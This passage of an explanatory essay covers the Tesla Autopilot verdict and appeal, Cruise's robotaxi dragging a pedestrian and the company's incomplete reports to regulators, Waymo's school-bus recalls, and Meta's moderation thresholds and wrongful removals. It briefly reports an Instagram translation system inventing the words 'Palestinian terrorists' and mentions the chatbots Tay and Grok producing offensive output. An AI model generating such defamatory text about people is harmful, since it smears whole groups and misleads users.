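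Some undisputed facts also counted against Tesla. The company told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, yet it let them turn on Autopilot on two-lane county roads like this one. The car locked drivers out of Autopilot after repeated inattention, which Tesla called a "strikeout", but they could unlock it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the final trip. Tesla recorded them but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

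Tesla (2025), in a motion filed after the verdict, called McGee the sole cause of the crash. Its case was substantial:

- McGee had received four visual warnings and one audible one in the last 75 seconds, including a notice that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He had never read the manual.
- SAE guidance left it to drivers to decide where to use a Level 2 system. More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, used "geofencing" to confine it to approved roads.
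- In tests by Tesla's expert, none of the leading 2019 cars could have avoided the crash.

The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot, but argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off such roads and monitored drivers better. One of them thought a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, told the jury that Tesla's warnings were hard to find in the electronic manual and that the company knew drivers were ignoring its alerts, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). Tesla's crash tests measured whether other cars' emergency systems would have worked with driver assistance turned off, which did not address the plaintiffs' question of why Autopilot was available to McGee on that road at all.

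The experiment label also came up at the trial, this time from the plaintiffs. *Experts lay into Tesla safety in federal autopilot trial* reports that Angulo had told NBC in 2023, "I feel like we were experimented on". Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that jurors could consider punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. She wrote that they could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life for the sake of developing their product" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

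Tesla's own defence partly supported this theory. The car's software had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alert nor braked. Tesla explained that the software had detected them in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not control the car. It added that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, the same worry that led Uber's engineers to delay braking in Tempe. Tesla also argued that geofencing would have slowed safety improvements by "limiting Autopilot data gathering to a handful of already-approved roads". This is reasonable as engineering, but it means that letting people use Autopilot on roads excluded by the manual also helped Tesla develop its software. Tesla had described Autopilot as a beta in 2016, but in 2025 its lawyers called it "state-of-the-art", since admitting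 that the product was unfinished would have helped the other side.

### How $129 million became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assigned McGee 67 percent of the responsibility and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation, but all of the punitive damages:

| | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
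| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

McGee's share was the remaining $86.43 million of the loss, and he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

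The victims were bystanders, which mattered a great deal because blaming the driver is a much stronger defence when the driver or his family is the plaintiff. If McGee had sued, a finding that he was 67 percent at fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had already won a trial over the death of a driver who had been drinking, and had settled, on the eve of trial, a suit over a driver who died while playing a game on his phone.

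Jay DeSanto, a lawyer at the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive damages have no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the harm, while punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company can be reckless and still be only a third responsible for the harm. Tesla's better argument is that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow them in another fatal Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, partly because Tesla had followed industry standards.

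Tesla also objects to the plaintiffs' lawyers telling jurors that the company had hidden the crash data and that this showed "consciousness of guilt". By Tesla's account, Bloom had found no bad faith and ruled that the company's handling of the data could not support punitive damages, but let the lawyers raise it as evidence of a defect. Cummings later said she thought the jury had punished a cover-up. If she and Tesla are both right, part of the $200 million was for something the judge had ruled out.

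Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those states filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, as did several business groups. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

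The court could throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, it is $387 million and the punitive award stands. Tesla argues that the cap should be based only on its own share of the compensation, $42.57 million. That would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and Tesla's total to $170.28 million. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share, which would reduce the total to $85.14 million.

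Tesla has settled at least one more lawsuit over an Autopilot death, Carscoops reported in September (*Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Settlements pay families sooner and spare them a trial, but they end the case without a finding about who was at fault.

### Changing the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged Tesla for using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website and for describing a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." None of the cars could drive themselves. In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that the marketing was misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave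 Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot".

Tesla never served a suspension. It had already renamed the more expensive package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and by February 17, 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). In October Tesla also dropped its "Self-Driving" branding in Europe to satisfy regulators there.

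The finding against Tesla led to a change in wording because the DMV's case was about misleading advertising, which Tesla could correct by making accurate statements. The DMV did not have to prove that the names had caused a crash, which would have been difficult. McGee, for example, testified that Musk's claims had not influenced his decision to buy the car. The narrow charge made the case easier to win, but it also limited the remedy. The corrective action the DMV announced did not include better monitoring of drivers or limits on where they could use the system.

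An accurate name may still save lives if it makes drivers more careful. It will also help Tesla in court, because someone who buys a system labelled "Supervised" would struggle to claim they didn't know it needed supervision. But a new name does not eliminate automation complacency, which remains a problem according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Full Self-Driving also now works on all kinds of roads, including quiet residential streets.

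Buyers seeking refunds have had less success than the DMV. In a separate federal case, California customers allege that Tesla falsely advertised its cars as having all the hardware needed for full self-driving and persuaded them to pay extra for software that doesn't work. Tesla denies this. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of them to sue together as a class. She reasoned that buyers had probably seen the claim on Tesla's website, because Tesla has no independent dealers and the site was typically the only written source of details about the packages (quoted in Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

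On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision. The judges held that the plaintiffs could not show every member of the class had seen the hardware claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the claim was false. The lawsuit continues, but for now the buyers cannot pursue it as a group, and few people will pay a lawyer to recover the price of one software package.

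## Cruise and Waymo: software faults, recalls and misleading a regulator

Uber and Tesla could each blame the person behind the wheel. Cruise and Waymo robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so after a dangerous failure the company has to blame its software or somebody outside the car. In Cruise's worst crash, its software and another driver were both at fault. Cruise, a San Francisco company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), told reporters about the other driver but left out what its own car had done next.

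### Two collisions and a drag

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street against the signal at Market Street in San Francisco. The Nissan was traveling at about 22 mph and had not braked. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds later. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police judged that driver most at fault.

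Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data. Its analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan and had predicted that their paths might cross, but not that she might land in the robotaxi's lane. It began to brake a quarter of a second before hitting her, which slowed the robotaxi only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

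The dragging had a separate cause. After any collision, the software chose between stopping and pulling over, depending partly on which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the neighbouring lane. The software wrongly classified the frontal collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where its rules allowed it to stop, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not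 have driven on without checking.

Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked the next day whether the company should ground its cars until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an engineering term for a very rare situation. That was a fair description of a pedestrian being thrown through the air, but less so of the pull-over, which was a programmed response to a misjudged collision and could have happened again to anyone lying low in front of the car.

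### What Cruise told people the next day

The first news reports blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan, and Cruise's executives were determined to correct them. Shortly after midnight, staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." They did not yet know that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity described the dragging in a message channel with 77 employees, and by 6:45 a.m. the senior leaders were discussing it.

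They decided not to correct the statement. Well into the afternoon, Cruise kept giving it to reporters, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact, although senior members of the communications team now knew the statement was false. Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, citing a local politician.

Cruise treated officials differently. Its staff planned to show them a 45-second video that included the dragging, and then wait for questions. Four of the day's conversations went as follows:

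| Time on October 3 | Officials | What they saw | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that kept freezing; the presenter stopped it at the impact and did not restart it | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | California's DMV and highway patrol | Disputed: most of Cruise's staff recalled showing the full video, with glitches, while the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | No |
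| About 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), by phone | Nothing; Cruise's employee said he offered the video, and the commission's analyst denied it | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times, without interruption | Yes, because the officials noticed it and asked |

The last meeting is good evidence that Cruise had no general plan to hide the dragging. But its staff knew that the earlier videos had failed, and they did not explain aloud what the videos were meant to show. According to an employee's notes from before the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "biggest issue candidly." After the DMV meeting, according to a colleague who had not been there, one participant said that they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask." Quinn Emanuel tried to establish which video the DMV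 had seen, but found the computer evidence inconclusive. It called the dispute "beside the point" because Cruise should have told the officials what happened.

### The written report

Cruise also owed NHTSA a written account. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. In 2023 the order covered crashes that caused injury or property damage if an automated driving system had been on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The company had to report within a day and send updates after 10 and 30 days, and its account had to include "post-crash details". The rule matters more for robotaxis than for most cars, because the company holds nearly all the data and there may be no driver or passenger to question.

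Cruise left the first report to a paralegal, who later said that he had not heard about the dragging. He wrote that the Nissan had been "launching" the woman in front of the robotaxi. Colleagues changed the word to "deflecting", but none discussed adding what the robotaxi did afterwards. Cruise filed the report, which omitted the dragging, at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video, which showed it. In the 10-day report, Cruise stated that there was nothing to update. It first mentioned the dragging in the 30-day report, on November 3, after GM had pressed for it.

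### The suspension

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. The commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) allowed Cruise to charge fares for driverless rides on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting such services expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles in San* (2023).

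On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits but still let it test with safety drivers. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds. Two were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the danger called for immediate action. The others were that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that an "act or omission" had made its testing an unreasonable risk. In the suspension order, California DMV (2023) explained that the omission affected safety because the agency could not properly judge whether Cruise's cars were safe without knowing about the dragging. It had learned of the car's second movement from another government agency.

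Vogt phoned the DMV's director that morning and asked whether he wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident." Cruise had used that label since the first night. It accurately described the first collision, but the DMV was acting on what happened after that collision.

Cruise stopped its driverless operations in every city that week and recalled all 950 of its cars in November. It told NHTSA that a software update would have kept the car stationary on October 2. Vogt and his co-founder Dan Kan resigned. *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens from a robotaxi* (Lynch, 2023) reported that Cruise dismissed nine executives, including the chief operating officer, on December 13. The next day Cruise announced it would cut about 900 of its 3,800 jobs, according to Shepardson. It also paid the injured woman $8 million, SFist (2024) reported.

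### Was it deliberate?

Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. In January 2024 it blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. However, it concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging from one agency would be unlikely to send the footage to another on the same day.

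The firm had not interviewed the regulators, and its clients included GM as well as Cruise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but covered none of GM's. This matters because GM, as the majority owner, could also have asked what Cruise had told regulators.

Three government bodies then penalised Cruise:

| Penalised by | Date | For what | Penalty |
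|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 30, 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of supervision |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | Giving NHTSA a false record | $500,000 and a three-year agreement |
| Total | | | $2,112,500 |

Cruise first offered the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. A CPUC judge asked why the company should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to a commission ruling. Cruise eventually agreed to that amount, the legal maximum, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, SFist noted. *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash that led* (Chapman, 2024) reported that NHTSA's consent order, a settlement that binds the company to certain steps, required a plan for better crash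 reporting and quarterly meetings with the agency. Cruise maintained that it had acted in good faith, the Products Liability Law Reporter noted.

Six weeks later, Cruise admitted to the more serious act of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can still take the charge to court if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. Prosecutors cited Cruise's cooperation, including publishing the Quinn Emanuel findings, and the departure of the employees it held responsible as reasons for leniency.

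The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent. They may differ partly because they concern different acts. In its own summary, Cruise said the law firm's finding was about the spoken briefings on October 3, where bad internet connections offer an innocent explanation. The criminal charge concerned the written report, where a bad connection could not explain an omission. The prosecutors also had access to privileged documents and witnesses. However, companies accept such agreements partly to avoid the risk of a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence of anyone's state of mind than a verdict would have been.

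Prosecutors in the Cruise case charged the company and announced no charge against any individual, whereas those in Tempe charged Uber's safety driver and cleared the company.

All three penalties were for what Cruise had reported or failed to report, not for hitting and dragging the woman or for releasing software that could mistake a frontal collision for a side impact. The software fault led to a recall and an update. If Cruise had described the dragging in its first meetings and reports, these penalties would have had no basis, although the DMV could still have suspended the permits on safety grounds.

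On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. GM had invested more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), so the fines were trivial by comparison. The interruption probably cost more than the fines, because Cruise had gone more than a year without carrying passengers in driverless cars.

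### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has mostly treated its failures as defects. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 robotaxis that could run into gates, chains and similar barriers. It knew of 16 such collisions, none of which caused injuries, and had already updated the software.

Waymo's school-bus problem has lasted longer. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The software could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then drive past it while the lights were still flashing. On December 10 Waymo filed a recall, which *Waymo under NHTSA recall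 query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) says covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo said it had finished updating them on November 17, so the recall, like many of Tesla's, recorded a repair the company had already made remotely. The filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

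These figures do not show that the update made the cars worse. NHTSA has not made the total public, and the cars may have driven many more miles after the update than before it, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may have worked, but a car is cited only if someone catches it, and schools close for part of that period. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate or what had caused the later incidents.

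On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that the company had contacted NHTSA the same day. The agency opened an investigation.

### Why the outcomes differed

The severity of the harm explains part of the difference. Cruise's car badly injured a woman and then made her situation worse, whereas Waymo reported no collisions in its school-bus recall. That alone could reasonably lead an agency to suspend Cruise's driverless cars and let Waymo's keep operating. Severity also explains the two grounds for the DMV's suspension that concerned the cars, but it doesn't explain the penalties.

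Cruise's lack of candour directly explains those penalties, and it probably affected the suspension too. The DMV had the full video by October 13. At a meeting on October 16, DMV and highway patrol officials accused Cruise of having misled them, and a patrol official told a Cruise executive that they felt they had been "punked." The DMV suspended Cruise on October 24. It may simply have needed 11 days to act on the video, but the timing is not the only evidence of its motive, since two of its four stated grounds were about disclosure.

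No comparable accusation against Waymo had emerged by late 2026. But Waymo had less opportunity to conceal its school-bus violations, because other people had recorded them. Its record is therefore consistent with greater honesty than Cruise's but does not prove it.

There is less support for the idea that Waymo was treated more leniently because it had a better safety record. Before the crash, Cruise could cite five million miles of driving, although NHTSA's investigation of the company covered four incidents involving pedestrians. Waymo's cars repeated a known violation after the company had reported a fix. If regulators had judged the companies mainly on repeated violations, Waymo would have fared worse.

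The companies' standing affected their owners' decisions more than the regulators'. GM was losing money on Cruise and chose to stop funding it, while Alphabet has kept Waymo going. Cruise also had poor relations with San Francisco's transport agency, which Cruise staff regarded as an adversary, but nothing in the official documents suggests that regulators favoured Waymo. A simpler explanation for the different treatment is that the regulators had different powers. The recorded school-bus violations took place in Texas and Georgia, where California's DMV has no authority, and NHTSA deals with defects mainly through recalls because it does not issue permits for robotaxi services.

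NHTSA's query is still open, and if the agency finds that the update was inadequate, Waymo will have to repair its cars again. Waymo's position would be more like Cruise's if investigators found that the company had known the update was failing and had not told them.

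## Meta's wrongful removals: bug, bias or policy

Investigators could reconstruct the Uber and Cruise crashes second by second because each was a single event. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes many mistakes across the posts of billions of people, which its software screens. A user whose post disappears can seldom tell whether the software misread it or a rule forbade it. At different times Meta has attributed wrongful removals to a bug, to human error and, since January 2025, to its own past policies.

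### How a threshold produces errors

Automated moderation relies on classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The company sets a threshold, and the software removes posts that score above it. Meta says its automated tools find over 90 percent of the content it judges to break its rules before anyone reports it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023).

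Suppose people post a million comments in a day and 10,000 of them break the rules. Suppose also that the scores are accurate, so about 60 percent of the comments scoring around 60 are violations. The counts below are invented, but Meta reportedly used the three thresholds in 2023.

| Threshold | Comments removed | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Violations left up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 5,500 |
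| 40% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 25% | 14,000 | 8,700 | 5,300 | 1,300 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 percent catches 3,000 more violations and removes 2,000 more permitted comments. Lowering it further to 25 percent catches only another 1,200 violations and removes another 2,800 permitted comments. Nobody at the company chooses which permitted comments are removed, and each of these removals is an error, but whoever sets the threshold can estimate in advance how many there will be. The lower setting may still be right if the comments it catches are threats during a war.

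A classifier that learned from few examples of a dialect may give harmless phrases in it high scores. If only 60 percent of the comments scoring above 80 in that dialect broke the rules, 2,000 of the 5,000 removals would be wrong instead of 500. Speakers of the dialect would lose more permitted comments even though the company applied the same threshold to everyone.

### Three explanations in May 2021

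In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from the East Jerusalem neighbourhood of Sheikh Jarrah grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians posted videos of the events, and many of the posts vanished. By May 10 the digital-rights group 7amleh had received more than 200 complaints about deleted posts and suspended accounts on Instagram and Twitter, according to Gulf Today's *Instagram Twitter blame glitches for deleting Palestinian posts* (2021).

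Meta, then named Facebook, gave different explanations for different failures. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, blamed a "technical bug" for the disappearance of stories (posts that last 24 hours) worldwide, The New Arab reported. Instagram said its automated systems had suspended accounts by mistake. When Instagram hid posts with hashtags for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, Facebook first said it had restricted them "in error". It then told staff that Al-Aqsa was also the name of an organisation under American sanctions, and finally a spokesperson blamed human error, according to BuzzFeed News.

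The bug explanation was largely true, although CJR quoted an adviser at 7amleh who called it "neither logical nor convincing". In a review Meta later commissioned, the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) recorded a worldwide fault on May 5 and 6 that affected stories containing re-shared posts. The "human error" explanation was also true. An employee in Meta's outsourced services had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and had put the Al-Aqsa mosque's hashtag on a blocklist.

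BSR, however, presented the blocklist mistake as an example of poor oversight at Meta. It recommended that Meta's own staff approve any keyword an outside contractor wanted to block. Calling the mistake "human error", like calling a crash "operator error", drew attention to the last person to act and away from the missing check.

Meta publicly explained the hashtag block the day after employees reported it, but it did not fully repair the effects of its wrongful removals. Each removal could add a strike to the user's account, which can make the account's posts harder to find, and BSR found that false strikes stayed in place unless the user appealed. Senior executives apologised to the Palestinian prime minister on May 20, according to QUT's *Social media platforms are complicit in censoring Palestinian voices*. *Instagram making changes to its algorithm* (Lyons, 2021) reported that Instagram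 also stopped favouring original stories over re-shared ones. That preference had been a design choice unrelated to the bug.

### What "unintentional" settled

The review was partly a response to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals against its moderation decisions and advise it on policy. In September 2021 the Board asked for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. BSR's review, published a year later, found no intentional bias, meaning deliberately different treatment. It did find several instances of unintentional bias, in which neutral-looking rules or processes affect some people differently.

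Some of the wrongful removals came from Meta's tools and staffing. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts more thoroughly. Its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect, and the software was trained on reviewers' decisions, so it probably learned their mistakes. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting, and it left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules.

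The policy itself was another cause. Meta bans praise of "dangerous organizations", and its list of them draws on American terrorist designations, which disproportionately cover Muslim groups. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could break the rule just by praising something their government had done. A more accurate classifier would enforce the rule more thoroughly, so fixing this part of the disparity required changing the policy.

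Nobody knew how many posts in either language broke the rules, so a higher removal rate in one could not by itself prove bias. BSR also found errors in other directions, including wrongful penalties on Israeli accounts and praise of Hamas that Meta left up.

The distinction cleared Meta of the most serious charge, that it had set out to silence Palestinians, but not of responsibility. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Meta says it follows, a company should address harm it does to people's rights, whether or not it intended that harm. But these principles are not law, and BSR wrote that its findings implied no legal breach. Meta (2022) accepted in its reply that it had work to do, but added that neither publishing the reply nor acting on the recommendations was an admission of wrongdoing.

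Rights groups welcomed the review, but their joint statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2022), still accused Meta of "constant and deliberate" censorship. BSR's findings don't support the charge of deliberate censorship in May 2021. The critics have a stronger case about what came next, because Meta knew the likely causes from September 2022, and if it left one of them unaddressed, that was a decision about priorities. Some causes were hard to fix quickly. Training a Hebrew classifier, for example, takes a lot of Hebrew text.

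### What Meta adopted

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta initially promised to carry out ten and parts of four more, said it would study six, and rejected one, a proposal to fund research into what counter-terrorism law requires of platforms. By September 2022 it had launched a Hebrew classifier and required its own teams to approve additions to blocklists. In November 2024, three and a half years after the removals, it began sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect.

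In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented. This total is generous because Meta's definition of "complete" includes partial implementation of what it had promised. Meta was still working on publishing how many posts it removed at governments' request. It dropped a proposal to tell users exactly how a post had broken a rule, citing higher priorities, and also dropped one to measure hate speech by the group targeted, such as Jews or Muslims. Civil-society groups had already called Meta's response insufficient in a letter published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

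### October 2023: lower thresholds and a false translation

After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, violent and hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta cut its confidence threshold for hiding comments in the region from 80 to 40 percent. When such comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, it cut the threshold there to 25 percent, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The Journal's article, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), quoted an employee who wrote that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed". It also reported that Meta's tools sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data to work well, a year after Meta launched its Hebrew classifier.

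Meta chose to set a lower threshold for comments from the Palestinian territories, and that choice fits BSR's definition of intentional bias better than anything BSR found in 2021. A comment with a score of 30 would disappear if it came from Ramallah but stay up if it came from Haifa. This difference doesn't show that Meta was hostile to Palestinians. Meta said it set the threshold lower because more comments from there broke its rules. That may be true, but people there who followed the rules still lost more of their comments.

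The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* confirms that Meta lowered thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza, knowing this would remove more permitted posts. It does not mention a separate Palestinian setting. The decision also notes that Meta improved on 2021 by withholding strikes when its software removed copies of banned videos.

Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases of suppressed posts and accounts in October and November 2023, and 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine. The appeal system did not work in more than 300 cases. The organisation warned that its sample might not reflect the overall pattern because it had publicly asked for examples. The cases show that wrongful removals were numerous, but not how much more often they affected one side.

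The same month, Instagram mistranslated a user's profile, an error unrelated to thresholds. The profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Instagram translated this as "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom." Without "Palestinian" and the flag, it correctly translated the Arabic as "Thank God", 404 Media reported. The system had produced the offensive words itself, as the chatbots Tay and Grok have done on social media.

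Meta told a reporter that it had "fixed a problem that briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" and apologised. Six days later it had still not explained the cause, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. The Verge's *Meta's moderators can't agree on how to deal with harmful content* (2023) reported that Meta staff had declared an emergency and that an internal investigation blamed "hallucinations" by a machine-learning system. "Hallucinations" describes the output more than its cause. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought the system must have learned the association from its training data. If so, Meta might have caught it by testing translations of common Palestinian phrases, though Nicholas was unsure how much anyone could have prevented.

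### "Too many mistakes"

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the errors differently in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, saying that Meta's complex moderation systems made too many mistakes and censored too much (Zuckerberg, 2025). Meta would now use automated scanning mainly for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For lesser violations, it would wait for users to report a post, and it would require higher confidence before its software removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that, as a trade-off, Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

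In the invented example, this means moving from 40 percent back to 80, which cuts wrongful removals from 2,500 to 500 but raises the number of violations left up from 2,500 to 5,500.

This explanation was more candid than "technical error" because it treated the number of mistakes as the company's choice. In 2021 a Meta policy employee told colleagues that the Al-Aqsa removals "never should have happened under our policies." Now Zuckerberg said that the policies had produced wrongful removals. But he also blamed governments and the established media for pushing companies to censor. He announced that Meta would move moderation teams from California to Texas to address suspicions of liberal bias. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* pointed out that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, had set the policies.

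The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission about automated mistakes. It hoped that Meta would relax its rules for everyone, since reports that week had described heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ posts. Calling the errors a policy failure also justified less moderation, a remedy that suited Meta but would not help anyone who had already lost an account.

Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and violent content became slightly more common on Facebook. A higher threshold would produce both changes even if the classifiers had not improved.

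### The suspensions of 2025

In June 2025, amid complaints from users, Meta admitted that a "technical error" had suspended some Facebook groups. One group, with more than 680,000 members who shared memes about bugs, was suspended for supposedly breaking the rules on dangerous organisations. An administrator of a 3.5-million-member group about AI got it back within hours and received the message "Our technology made a mistake suspending your group." But Meta denied a wider problem, according to BBC News' *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*.

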